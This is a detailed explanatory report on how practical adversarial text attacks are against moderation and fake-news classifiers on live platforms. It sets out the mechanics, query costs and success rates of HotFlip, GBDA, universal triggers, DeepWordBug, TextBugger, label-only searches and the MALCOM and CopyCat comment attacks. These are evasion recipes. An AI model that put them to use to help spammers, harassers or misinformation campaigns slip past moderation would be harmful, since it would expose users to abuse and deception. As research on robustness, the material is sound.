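# How practical are adversarial text attacks on live online platforms?

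## What it means to attack a text classifier on a live platform

A text classifier is a machine-learning model that labels or scores text, for example as toxic or acceptable, spam or legitimate, false news or real. Social networks, forums and online marketplaces use these models because their users post more than staff could read. European Union law requires platforms to file a record of each decision to remove or restrict user content, and the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists about 3.8 billion such records, filed by 367 platforms over six months. Platforms made 43% of those decisions fully automatically. These figures cover every kind of content, so the share for text alone may differ.

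An adversarial text is worded or altered so that a classifier misjudges it but people still read it as the author intended. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classes this as evasion, in which the attacker changes only the input to a finished model and not the model itself. NIST notes that by 2004 researchers had shown that adversarial examples exist for the linear classifiers in spam filters. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) surveys attacks on classifiers of rumours, satire, clickbait, spam, hate speech, misinformation and sentiment. It sorts the attacks by the size of the change, from single characters to words to whole sentences.

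Most research on adversarial text attacks measures whether a model gives the wrong answer, but a spammer or harasser cares whether the post appears, stays up and reaches readers.

### One post's way through a platform

When a user of a large social network posts a comment insulting another user, the platform can check whether a script is doing the posting and whether the account is genuine before any model processes the text. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that the content classifier at Facebook is the last of four layers of defence against spam.

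If the comment gets that far, the classifier returns a prediction, such as the probability that the text is bullying. Meta (2022), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describes a separate "enforcement technology" that uses the model's output to determine whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to human reviewers. Meta also acts on new posts that match, or nearly match, material already found to break the rules. A wording that gets past the classifier may therefore stop working as soon as a copy is found to break the rules.

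Bullying is a typical case for human review, because the same words can be abuse between strangers and a joke between friends. Meta's *How review teams work* uses it as an example of a post that the technology may not classify with confidence. Such a post goes to a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass it on to specialists. Meta says it has more than 15,000 reviewers. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", in which people keep the most complex and consequential decisions, including the final say on appeals against disabled accounts.

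Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, describe tiers of this sort as common among online platforms, where an automated moderator sorts content into safe and unsafe and doubtful cases may go to a person. An edit that only makes the classifier less certain may therefore gain the attacker little more than a delay, because it may move the text from automatic removal to a reviewer's queue, where a trick aimed at the model has no effect.

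Finally, EU law determines some of what the poster learns. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), requires hosting services to give affected users a statement of reasons when they remove or demote a post or suspend an account. The statement must include, where relevant, information on the use of automated means. Article 20 gives users of all but the smallest platforms at least six months to complain free of charge, and staff must supervise the outcome. Complaining helps people the classifier has wrongly flagged, but it is of little use to an evader because a person would then review the text.

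The law does not guarantee attackers an explanation in two cases. Article 17 exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which includes much spam. It also covers only restrictions, so a poster whose comment stays up cannot tell whether the classifier scored it as harmless, scored it just below the threshold, or has not scored it yet. Apruzzese and colleagues call a machine-learning system "invisible" when ordinary users may not know whether it did anything, when, why, or what changed as a result.

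### What the attacker knows and what comes back

Researchers classify attacks first by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, matter most here because an attacker can use them to compute which small change to the text would most increase the model's error. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and works through the same interface as any other user. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its weights.

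A query is a text that an attacker submits in order to see the response, which may be a number (score feedback) or only a decision (label feedback). Score feedback is much more useful in practice. If changing one word lowers a toxicity score from 0.91 to 0.84, the attacker knows that the change helped and can build on it. With label feedback, both versions come back as "removed", and the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. In the threat model of Yang and colleagues, an adversary with an ordinary user account sees safe or unsafe outcomes, and sees confidence scores only where the system shows them.

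For machine-learning classifiers in general, NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can run that many very quickly against a model on their own machine, but on a social network each query is a post, and the platform can limit or close the accounts involved.

An attacker can avoid most of these queries by using a substitute model, a model they control that does the same job as the hidden target. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the substitute and submits only the finished text to the real system. Researchers call it transfer when a text prepared on one model also fools another. Someone still has to find or train the substitute, and NIST notes that some ways of training one rely on queries to the target. The attacker also can't know whether the text will transfer until they submit it.

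### Three different targets

Papers on adversarial text tend to describe their results as attacks on "real-world" or "deployed" systems, but these terms can refer to very different targets. The target may be a model on the researcher's own computer, a commercial classification service that returns a label or score for any text sent to it, or a live platform where people post under accounts and a classifier is one part of a larger moderation system.

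| | Model on the researcher's computer | Classification service | Live platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker submits | Any text | Any text, within a quota | A post or comment from an account |
| What comes back | Anything, including the model's internal values | A label or score, usually at once | The post stays, disappears or loses reach, perhaps much later |
| What else stands in the way | Nothing | Fees and usage limits | Account checks, other filters, user reports, reviewers |

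The best-known classification service in this literature is Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity and is made by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Publishers and platforms have used it to moderate discussions, so attacks on it are somewhat relevant to them, but each platform chooses its own threshold and what to do with comments that score above it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026. After that, nobody will be able to use the service or retest published attacks against it.

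Most experiments attack something easier than a live platform. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, observe that most studies attack a single model in isolation. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the four leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021 and found that 20% ran experiments on real machine-learning systems. (Most of the 88 papers deal with images, so the share for text may differ.) Even careful studies can describe one target and test another. Yang and colleagues define their attacker as someone with an ordinary account on a social network or forum, but the thirteen moderation systems they test include commercial interfaces and open-source models, which can be queried without posting anything. Such tests measure how well the classifier withstands attack, but not whether the account would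 have survived long enough to use the result.

A platform can be easier to beat than its model. Evtimov and colleagues, who had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, found that weaknesses often came from the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate did not fix those errors. A laboratory test of the model alone would have missed them, so such tests can understate the danger as well as overstate it.

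### Two different aims

The attacker's aim changes the task about as much as the target does. In the familiar case, attackers want to get their own posts past the classifier. They start with an existing text, such as a spammer's advertisement or a harasser's insult, which the attack edits or adds to. This is the seed text. Attackers can't change it freely because it must still convey their message. An insult fails if the person it is aimed at can't decipher it, even if it gets past the classifier.

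Other attackers want to change the verdict on somebody else's item. Some detectors of false news use the comments under an article as evidence about it, so an attacker who can't edit the headline or story can still try to change the verdict by posting a comment. *MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) studies this added-comment attack, which aims either to pass false news off as real or to have real news flagged as false.

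Here the constraints are nearly the reverse. The attacker has no message to preserve, so the comment can say anything that fits the thread. But the attacker also has no text to start from, and must write, copy or generate a comment before using a method that edits existing text. The attacker also gets less feedback. Under Article 17, the platform sends the statement of reasons to the user whose content it restricted, here the person who posted the article. The commenter can only watch whether the article disappears, which other people's comments, a fact-check or a reviewer could equally have caused.

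### What an attack costs

Security engineers have long used the term "work factor" for the effort that an attacker must spend to get through a defence. Evtimov and colleagues recommend it for machine learning, on the ground that perfect security is usually impossible and a defence does its job when an attack costs more than it brings in. Against a text classifier the effort has six parts:

- Model access. The attacker may hold the target's weights, hold a substitute, or have nothing but the box in which users type.
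- Seed text. It may be the attacker's own message, or the attacker may have to find or produce it.
- Queries. Their number counts, and so does the kind of feedback each one returns.
- Accounts. The attacker has to create, buy or hijack them, and may lose them with each failed attempt.
- Skill and time. This covers setting up the tools, training substitutes, reading ambiguous responses and starting again after the platform changes something.
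- Readability. People must still be able to take in the text, and if the attack is to stay hidden they must not find it odd.

Research papers usually measure an attack's effort in queries, if they measure it at all, and often leave out the human labour. Apruzzese and colleagues show how misleading this can be, using data from a 2021 competition. Contestants had to alter ten phishing webpages so that they would get past seven detectors, each of which returned a score. The winners, a team of two, needed 320 queries, a contestant working alone needed 608, and another team, which had evidently automated its attempts, made 9,982. Although the winners used the fewest queries of the three, they finished on day 42, a month after the lone contestant. Neither queries nor days reliably reflect labour, since the winners were deliberately waiting to see what their rivals did, and the team that made nearly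 ten thousand queries probably spent little human effort. On a live platform, that team would also have needed accounts to send all those queries.

Many reported success rates also don't account for readability. Yang and colleagues argue that the rate of evading a detector is not enough to measure success, and they ran user studies to test whether readers still recognised the harmful content. Without such a check, an attack can get a perfect score by making a sentence unreadable.

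In the systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, adversaries seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even though they knew every software component and all the model's parameters. Such white-box access helps attackers aim each attempt better, but on a live platform every further attempt requires another post and may lose them the account.

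## How gradient, trigger and character-editing attacks work, and what each needs

A classifier first splits a text into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. It is low when the model gives the correct label with high confidence, and high when the model gives another label a higher probability. The attacks below search for a change to the text that raises the loss enough to make the model give the wrong label.

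### Calculating which letter to change

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a model that reads news items letter by letter and sorts them into four subjects, such as business or sport. The model represents each letter as a vector with one slot for every symbol in its alphabet, with a 1 in that letter's slot and 0 in all the others. To replace an *a* with a *b*, the attacker moves the 1 from slot *a* to slot *b*.

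The gradient gives a number for each slot at each position in the text, namely the rate at which the loss would rise if the value in that slot grew slightly. HotFlip uses these numbers to estimate the effect of a swap:

estimated rise in loss = (gradient at slot *b*) − (gradient at slot *a*)

If the gradient is 0.9 at slot *b* and 0.2 at slot *a*, the estimated increase in loss from replacing *a* with *b* is 0.7. The attacker gets these numbers from one forward pass, in which the model processes the text, and one backward pass, which traces the loss back to the input. The largest difference marks the most promising swap in the text. Testing each swap directly would take its own forward pass, which means nearly 14,000 passes for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols.

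This is a first-order estimate, which treats the loss as a straight line. It can be wrong because the gradient describes only slight changes, while replacing a letter is a full jump from 0 to 1. Swaps also affect one another. HotFlip therefore recalculates the gradient after every swap and uses a beam search, which repeatedly extends each partly edited version of the text by one swap and keeps the best versions (ten in the experiments). Ten versions and eight swaps take about 80 forward and 80 backward passes. The same method covers added and dropped letters, because these amount to a series of swaps that shift the rest of the word by one place.

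The attack could change up to 10% of the characters in a news item. On average it needed to change 4.2% to produce a wrong label with at least 50% confidence. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required 90% confidence, it still worked on more than 90% of the texts. People could still read the altered items. When crowd workers sorted them by subject, median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%. One reason is that the attack changed a letter only if the result was a non-word, since turning one real word into another is more likely to change the meaning.

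The same arithmetic works for whole words, with one slot for each word in the model's vocabulary, but preserving the meaning is much harder. If the attack changes "good" to "bad" in a film review, the model should change its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar vector and the same part of speech, and did not replace common function words. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

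### Adjusting all the words at once

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, describe a method that includes meaning and fluency in its calculation. GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack) targets transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It uses a table with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row gives the probability of every token at that position, with most of the probability initially on the original token. The attacker adjusts the table until texts drawn from it fool the classifier.

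The difficulty is that drawing a token is an all-or-nothing choice, and such a choice has no gradient. GBDA replaces it with a set of weights, using a formula called the Gumbel-softmax:

weight of token *j* = exp((θ*j* + *gj*) / *T*) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all tokens

Here θ*j* is the table's entry for token *j*, *gj* is random noise and *T* is a setting called the temperature. The classifier receives a blend of token vectors in these proportions. Because the blend changes smoothly with the table's entries, the attacker can compute a gradient for every entry. A lower temperature brings the blend closer to a single real token.

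The attacker minimises a sum of three terms. The first falls to zero once the classifier scores a wrong label above the correct one by a set margin. The second penalises wording that is improbable under a language model, and the third penalises distance in meaning from the original. After 100 rounds of adjustment, the attacker draws up to 100 texts from the table, stopping at the first that fools the classifier. This takes about 20 seconds per text. The attack cut the accuracy of a news classifier built on BERT, a language model from Google, from 95% to 2.5%.

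These penalties discourage changes of meaning but don't rule them out. In one published example, a news item about the European Union's accession talks with Turkey became one about accession talks with Barcelona. That counts as a success in the experiment, but a spammer whose product name changed in the same way would gain nothing. GBDA also can only replace tokens, not add or remove them.

Both HotFlip and GBDA need the model's weights, so an outsider would have to run them on a substitute model and rely on transfer.

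### Finding one phrase for many texts

HotFlip and GBDA start afresh with every text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, instead searched for a single trigger that would work on a whole class of texts. To make a sentiment classifier label positive film reviews as negative, the search runs as follows:

1. Choose a length and fill it with a neutral word, such as "the the the". Longer triggers work better, but readers notice them more easily.
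2. Attach the phrase to the front of every review in a batch of positive reviews.
3. Compute the gradient at each word of the phrase and average it over the batch. The loss here measures the distance from the label the attacker wants ("negative"), so the aim is to lower it.
4. For each position in the phrase, use the averaged gradient to estimate which words in the vocabulary would lower the loss most, as HotFlip does. Try out the best 20 on the batch and keep the winner.
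5. Repeat with further batches until the phrase stops improving.

Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from the search, since it would be unsurprising if adding "awful" to a review changed its classification. The search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these three words to the start of positive reviews not used in the search cut the classifier's accuracy on them from 86% to 29%, so the trigger flipped about two thirds of the reviews it had classified correctly. A one-word trigger cut accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger cut it to 13%.

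Such nonsense can work because models pick up accidental patterns in their training data. Wallace and colleagues showed this in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Adding "nobody" to pairs in which one sentence did follow from the other made one model label 99% of them contradictions, and "nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the training data. The gradient was hardly necessary for this task, since words chosen only for their association with the label, such as "no" and "tv", cut the model's accuracy on those pairs from 89% to below 3%. In a question-answering task, however, phrases built from associated words did little better than inserting the attacker's chosen answer by itself.

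A trigger is independent of the input in that the same phrase can be used with many texts, but it must still be attached to one. The search measures the model's average loss on reviews with the phrase added, so it doesn't show how the model would label the phrase alone. The experiments don't show this either, because they count how often the trigger changes the model's label for an existing text.

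Supplying the seed text is a small burden for people who want to get their own message past a classifier, because the message is the seed text. They can copy a trigger that somebody else has found, without needing weights, queries or technical skill. But they don't know whether their message is among the third or so on which the trigger fails. Wallace and colleagues also suggest attaching a trigger sentence to a false news article, but in an added-comment attack the trigger can only go on a comment, which somebody must write first.

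"Zoning tapping fiennes" would also stand out to any reader, and a simple filter could catch it. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) notes that its words appear on average 14 times in the training data, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews. Song, Yu and colleagues looked for triggers that read more like English by searching the inputs of a text generator, which turns a vector of random numbers (the noise vector) into a short text. The attacker attaches that text to a batch of reviews, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the noise vector, and shifts the vector slightly in the direction that raises the loss.

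Song and colleagues kept the vector within a fixed distance of its starting point, because without this limit the process would drift towards vectors from which the generator produces gibberish. They ran 1,000 steps from each of 256 random starts, then ranked the resulting phrases by how much each one lowered the classifier's accuracy and by how probable its wording was according to the language model GPT-2.

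One result was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89% to 27%. A trigger of the same length from the older method cut it to 16%. Song and colleagues asked crowd workers which method's triggers were more natural, and 78% of the answers favoured the new ones. But a grammatical trigger can still be out of place in a film review. When workers judged whole texts, they accepted as natural 44% of reviews with the new triggers, 23% of those with the old ones and 83% of unaltered reviews.

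### Measuring which words matter

An attacker without the model's weights can't compute a gradient, but one who sees the model's scores can submit an edited text and measure how the score changes. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, used this idea in DeepWordBug. It ranks the words by importance, then misspells the most important ones.

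Gao and colleagues tried four ways of ranking the words. In the simplest, the attacker replaces each word in turn with an "unknown word" token and records how far the score falls. The second compares the score for the text up to and including a word with the score for the text before that word. The third makes the same comparison using the text from a word to the end, and the fourth combines the second and third. The attacker then works down the ranking and edits each word by swapping two neighbouring letters ("artsit" for "artist") or by replacing, deleting or adding one. The attacker stops when the total number of changes reaches a limit.

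Misspelling works well against word-based models because they rely on a fixed dictionary. Every word outside it gets the same "unknown" vector, so a typo that a reader barely notices removes the word's meaning for the model. The kind of typo therefore hardly matters, but the choice of word matters a great deal. With up to 30 edits per text, editing the words picked by the best ranking method cut a word-based model's accuracy by 68% of its original value, averaged over eight datasets, compared with 7% for randomly chosen words. Models that read single characters have no such dictionary, yet they still lost 48% under their best ranking method.

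Gao and colleagues also ranked words by the size of the gradient, which requires the weights, but this cut the word-based model's accuracy by only 16%. Access to the weights is therefore no advantage if the attacker uses it crudely. HotFlip instead uses the gradient to estimate the effect of a particular replacement.

The limit of 30 edits was generous. The news items in the study average 41 words, so an attack could misspell nearly three quarters of the words in an average item. The spam emails average 190 words, so 30 edits touch about 16% of the words, and accuracy on these emails fell from 96% to 26%. Gao and colleagues justify the limit by citing psychological research which found that people can read sentences with a small number of typos, but 30 typos in a 41-word item is not a small number.

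DeepWordBug uses few queries. The number needed for its ranking step is roughly proportional to the length of the text, and the attacker then makes the edits without checking whether each one helped.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, use more queries to change fewer words. Their method, which they also tried on commercial services, has a white-box version that ranks words by gradient and a black-box version that uses scores. In the black-box version, the attacker first submits each sentence of the text separately. The attacker then discards sentences that get a different label from the whole text, since they contribute little to its classification, and ranks the rest by score.

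Starting with the highest-ranked sentence, the attacker deletes one word at a time and notes how far the score falls. The word whose deletion makes the largest difference comes first. For that word the attacker prepares up to five altered versions:

- a space inside the word, if it has fewer than six characters ("f oolish" in their table of examples, although the word is longer than their own rule allows);
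- a missing letter, though never the first or last;
- two neighbouring letters in reverse order, if the word has more than four letters;
- a look-alike symbol or a neighbouring key in place of one letter, such as a zero for an "o";
- another word with a similar vector, such as "silly" for "foolish".

The attacker submits the text with each version of the word in turn and keeps the one that lowers the score most. If the label has not flipped, the attacker moves on to the next word, and at the end of the sentence, to the next sentence. Throughout, a separate program on the attacker's own computer compares the altered text with the original, which uses no queries. The attacker abandons the attempt if their similarity in meaning falls below 0.8.

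### What TextBugger costs in queries

Take a comment of 55 words in four sentences, and suppose that the label flips once the attacker has changed six words. The attacker needs one query for the score of the original, four to rank the sentences, 55 to rank the words and five for each of the six changed words:

1 + 4 + 55 + (6 × 5) = 90 queries

Every one of the 90 has to return a score, since deleting a single word would seldom change a bare label.

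Six words out of 55, or 11% of the comment, is a cautious assumption. When Li and colleagues attacked their own models, they changed an average of 4% to 10% of the words.

An attack that succeeds after changing six words needs at most about 90 queries, and often fewer are necessary for several reasons. The attacker doesn't rank the words in sentences that dropped out at the start. Ranking goes one sentence at a time and ends when the label flips, so later sentences may need no queries beyond their first. Only words of exactly five letters qualify for both the inserted space and the swapped letters, so most words allow at most four versions. If all six changed words were in one 14-word sentence, the total would be 1 + 4 + 14 + 24, or 43 queries.

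Li and colleagues draw the replacement word from the five nearest neighbours of the original. An attacker who submitted all five would test up to nine versions of each word, which could raise the total to 114.

The calculation also assumes that the attack works. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran TextBugger against a BERT classifier under fixed query limits. On news items averaging 43 words, the attack succeeded on only 24% of texts with 100 queries and 57% with 300. An attacker may therefore send more than 90 queries for a comment of this length and still fail.

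### Searching with labels only

An attacker who sees only labels has no ranking of words to work from. In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) instead damage the text until the label flips, then repair as much of it as they can.

The attacker first replaces words at random positions with random synonyms, submitting the text after each replacement, until the label flips or 30% of the words have changed. For a 43-word text, this step takes about 13 queries at most. The attacker then puts the original words back, starting with those that restore the most similarity, for as long as the wrong label holds.

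The third step is a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of altered texts that all get the wrong label. In each of up to 100 rounds, it favours the texts closest in meaning to the original, combines pairs of them by taking each word at random from one or the other, and looks for better synonyms for single words. It considers up to 50 synonyms for each word, and every candidate needs a query to check that the text still gets the wrong label, so improving one word can take dozens of queries.

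Later methods are designed to use fewer queries in this repair stage. LBA, from Guo, Zhong and colleagues, records which altered positions have coincided with a wrong label. It proposes a random synonym at one position, then uses this record and measures of similarity, grammar and fluency to estimate, on the attacker's own computer, whether the candidate is worth submitting. Only candidates that pass this partly random test use a query.

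Guo, Zhong and colleagues set three query budgets for each kind of text, based on how many queries a well-known attack with score feedback typically needs. The table gives the budgets and the share of texts on which each type of attack fooled BERT.

| Texts | Average length | Query budgets | Success with labels only | Success of TextBugger, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 20 words | 50 / 100 / 150 | 91% / 94% / 95% | 33% / 59% / 63% |
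| News items | 43 words | 100 / 200 / 300 | 78% / 86% / 88% | 24% / 46% / 57% |
| Reviews of businesses | 152 words | 200 / 400 / 600 | 97% / 99% / 99.6% | 38% / 63% / 76% |
| Full film reviews | 215 words | 400 / 700 / 1,000 | 87% / 89% / 93% | 45% / 70% / 76% |

The attacks with less information succeed more often because they begin by changing many words, while TextBugger changes as few as it can. All the label-only methods in the comparison share the same first step and therefore the same success rate, and they use their remaining queries to make the text more readable. On news items with 100 queries, successful attacks changed 8% of the words with TextBugger, 14% with LBA and 34% with HQA-Attack, an earlier label-only method.

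This makes the altered texts harder to read. Guo, Zhong and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate LBA's altered texts from the smallest budget, and it rated only 16% of the news items as fully understandable, compared with 68% of the full film reviews. Ten volunteers judged altered texts from the middle budget and recognised the original sentiment in 91% of the full reviews but only 70% of the short sentences, where each changed word carries more of the meaning. Comments on social networks are often closer in length to the short sentences. Scores therefore help an attacker mainly by making smaller changes possible.

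An attacker can also prepare the attack on a substitute model. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues used GPT-2 to prepare GBDA's table of probabilities, then submitted texts drawn from it to a BERT classifier one by one until the label changed. This took 107 queries on average for news items, and the attack needed only the label from each query.

On a live platform, even the smallest query budget for a 43-word text could mean 100 nearly identical posts. Guo, Zhong and colleagues warn that sending many similar inputs can expose the attacker. *SEP-Attack* (2026) also says the number of queries such methods need is difficult to achieve in real applications.

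### What each attack needs

In the table below, "weights" can mean the weights of the target or of a substitute. An attacker who has to train the substitute also needs labelled data, whichever gradient method they use. The last column counts queries to the target per text, excluding the final submission.

| Attack | Weights | Scores from the target | Labelled data | Seed text | Queries per text |
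|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Yes | No | Only the text's own correct label | Yes | None |
| GBDA | Yes, and a language model | No | Only the text's own correct label | Yes | None with the target's weights; about 107 for a news item when prepared on a substitute |
| Universal trigger | Yes, during the search; none to reuse a known trigger | No | Yes, batches of texts from the class to be flipped | Yes, any text of that class to attach it to | None |
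| DeepWordBug | No | Yes | No | Yes | Roughly in proportion to the number of words |
| TextBugger, black-box version | No | Yes | No | Yes | About 90 for 55 words, if six changes are enough |
| Label-only search | No | No, only labels | No | Yes | Budgets of 100 to 300 for 43 words and 400 to 1,000 for 215 words |

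## Where the starting text comes from

HotFlip, TextBugger and universal triggers all need a seed text. An attacker who comments under somebody else's article has to find or write one first, and the effort this takes depends on where the text comes from.

The 2026 survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* separates attacks that alter a false claim or article from attacks on the comments and other reactions around it. Le and colleagues examined the problem of finding starting text for comments most closely in their work on MALCOM, a program that writes the whole comment itself.

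### Five detectors that read comments

Le and colleagues attacked five false-news detectors that use readers' comments as evidence, including dEFEND, which analyzes an article's text together with the comments under it. They only prepared the comments and did not post them. In Penn State's account of the work, lead author Thai Le says that attackers can easily post from random accounts, but the study did not estimate what those accounts would cost.

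Le and colleagues took their data from two public collections. GossipCop has 4,792 articles that a fact-checking website had rated, with 116,308 comments from Twitter. PHEME has 5,476 rumours and confirmed reports about nine breaking news events, with 52,612 comments. The team kept only English comments of 5 to 20 words, trained the detectors on 90% of the articles and ran the attacks on the rest.

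Even without an attack, the detectors correctly classified only 65% to 76% of GossipCop articles and 61% to 78% of PHEME items. Detectors that already make this many errors are probably easier to mislead than more accurate ones.

### How MALCOM writes a comment without a seed

MALCOM's generator is a neural network that writes a comment one word at a time. Each word depends on the article, the words so far and a vector of random numbers, so the same article can yield many different comments. The generator first learns to imitate real comments on the training articles. The style module and the attack module then adjust it.

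The style module contains a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real comments from generated ones. The generator learns to write comments that are harder to tell from real ones. The module also penalises the generator when its comments, taken together, differ too much from the articles' titles, which keeps them on topic.

The attack module places each generated comment under its article and runs both through a detector whose weights the attacker has. If the attacker wants the label "real", the loss for one article is

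attack loss = −log(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the detector's probability that the article is false. At *p* = 0.9 the loss is 2.3, and at *p* = 0.2 it is only 0.2. Gradients of this loss flow back through the detector and the comment into the generator, which the Gumbel-softmax makes possible, as in GBDA. Training minimises the sum of four terms with equal weight: imitation, realism, relevance to the titles, and the attack loss.

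After training, the attacker gives the generator a new article, generates several comments and keeps the one closest to the article in topic. None of this involves querying the target. For an article titled "why hollywood won't cast renee zellweger anymore", MALCOM generated "why do we need to ruin this season".

Le and colleagues also removed each module in turn. On GossipCop, with full access to the detector and only the style module, the generator wrote fluent comments on the right topic, but the detector labeled just 43% of articles as real, compared with a baseline of 42%. With both modules, it labeled 98% as real. Without the style module, the attack worked just as well, but the generator tended to end up repeating a few words.

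People found the finished comments hard to spot. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw a machine-written comment next to a human one and picked out the machine's 54% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. The test drew only 120 responses. (Researchers have since posted machine-written comments on Reddit itself.)

### What each source of a first comment is worth

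To compare MALCOM with HotFlip, triggers and TextBugger, Le and colleagues had to give those methods something to edit. They considered four sources.

| Source of the first comment | What the attacker needs | Average success after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | Labour for every comment | Not measured |
| The article's own title | Nothing | 75% |
| One existing comment under the article | An article that already has comments | 78% |
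| A comment copied from a similar article with the wanted label | A collection of labelled articles with their comments | 89% |

Le and colleagues call writing by hand feasible in theory but very laborious. That is true for an attacker with hundreds of target articles. For a single article, writing a sentence of 5 to 20 words takes about a minute, and the harder problem is knowing which sentence would change the detector's output.

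The copied comment comes from a method called CopyCat. To make a false article pass as real, CopyCat finds real articles on a similar subject and picks one of their comments at random. It needs no access to any detector. The copied comment includes any wording in it that the detector has learned to associate with real news, which the false article's own title is less likely to contain.

The 89% is not a forecast. Le and colleagues say the three averages cover white-box and black-box attacks, but in their main results the same editing methods, starting from copied comments, average only 81% over both. The three averages may differ because they include other experiments. The differences between the sources, 11 and 14 percentage points in favour of copying, are more informative than the averages themselves.

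### When the seed matters more than the edit

In the main experiment, the attacker prepares each comment using one detector, a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads a text in order and keeps a running summary. The attacker then uses the comments against five hidden detectors, one of them another RNN. The target articles have no other comments. The table shows the share of articles that each detector labelled as real. The last two columns average the individual results that Le and colleagues published.

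| Attack | RNN used for preparation, GossipCop | Hidden RNN, GossipCop | Five hidden detectors, GossipCop | Five hidden detectors, PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.6% | 50.9% | 54.5% | 54.0% |
| Copied comment, unedited | 49.7% | 68.9% | 72.5% | 74.6% |
| Copied comment with HotFlip | 80.3% | 81.3% | 82.0% | 81.9% |
| Copied comment with a trigger | 92.9% | 76.3% | 77.0% | 77.2% |
| Copied comment with TextBugger | 74.9% | 73.6% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
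| MALCOM | 98.1% | 96.3% | 92.1% | 86.5% |

Le and colleagues don't define the baseline, but it is presumably the result with no added comment. They say the success rate covers articles that the detector would otherwise have classified correctly. If these were all false articles, the baseline would be zero. A baseline near 50% suggests that the count includes real articles, which the detector labels "real" even without an attack.

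The gains in the hidden RNN column are out of a possible 49 or so per 100 articles, because about 51 came out as real without an attack. Adding the copied comment gained 18.0, and changing a word in it with HotFlip gained another 12.4. MALCOM gained 45.4 in total. Assuming that no article moved from real to fake, the copied comment alone flipped 37% of the articles that an attack could flip, the copied comment with HotFlip flipped 62%, and MALCOM flipped 92%.

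The choice of seed therefore added more than the edit, including against all five hidden detectors on both collections. The copied comment added 19 points on average, and HotFlip added another 8. Triggers sometimes lowered the figure, as they did on GossipCop against TextCNN, one of the hidden detectors, where it fell from 77.4% for the unedited copy to 74.5%.

HotFlip can contribute more than the copied comment when the attacker has the target's weights. Against the RNN used to prepare the attack, the copied comment added only 8.1 points on GossipCop, while HotFlip added 30.6. HotFlip picks the word that this particular detector is most sensitive to, and much of that advantage disappears on another model. An attacker without the weights would do better to spend effort on finding a good comment than on refining its wording.

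The comparison favours the seed because it limited the edits. HotFlip and TextBugger replaced only one word in each comment, and the trigger search could use only 30 words typical of the article's topic. Looser limits would probably have made the edits more effective but the comments somewhat less readable.

The attacks also had the easiest possible setting, an article with no comments. In a test with full access to the detector, MALCOM still succeeded at least 80% of the time on articles with up to 20 existing comments, provided the attacker added at least 40% as many, or eight for an article with 20. A trigger attack needed one malicious comment, with its own seed, for every existing comment. On a live platform, posting eight comments under one article would probably also require several accounts.

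### What copying and generating cost instead

To copy a comment, an attacker needs a collection of reliably labeled articles and their comments. HotFlip and triggers also need a substitute detector, which the attacker has to train on such a collection. MALCOM needs all of this plus two more trained networks. Most of the work comes before the first attack, so MALCOM makes sense for attacking many articles but very little sense for attacking just one.

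Le and colleagues also assume that the attacker and the defender train on the same data. They argue that the two sides' collections would overlap heavily because reliable labels are scarce and fact-checkers publish theirs, but in the experiments the collections were identical. The attacker copied comments from this shared collection, so the hidden detectors had already trained on those comments, each paired with the label the attacker wanted. Copying might work less well against a platform that trains on private data. Le and colleagues list different training data as a question for future work, and recommend that platforms build private collections for this reason. They also tested the attacks against a defence that filters out misspelt and off-topic comments.

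An attacker who chooses which comments to copy carefully can avoid both editing them and generating new ones. Koren, Underwood and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fake News Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, chose real comments by their influence. They defined influence as how much a detector's confidence that an article is false changes when the comment is the only one under it. To promote a false article, they took comments from real articles and kept those that had made their own article look more real. The attacker adds one of these comments, unedited, to the false article.

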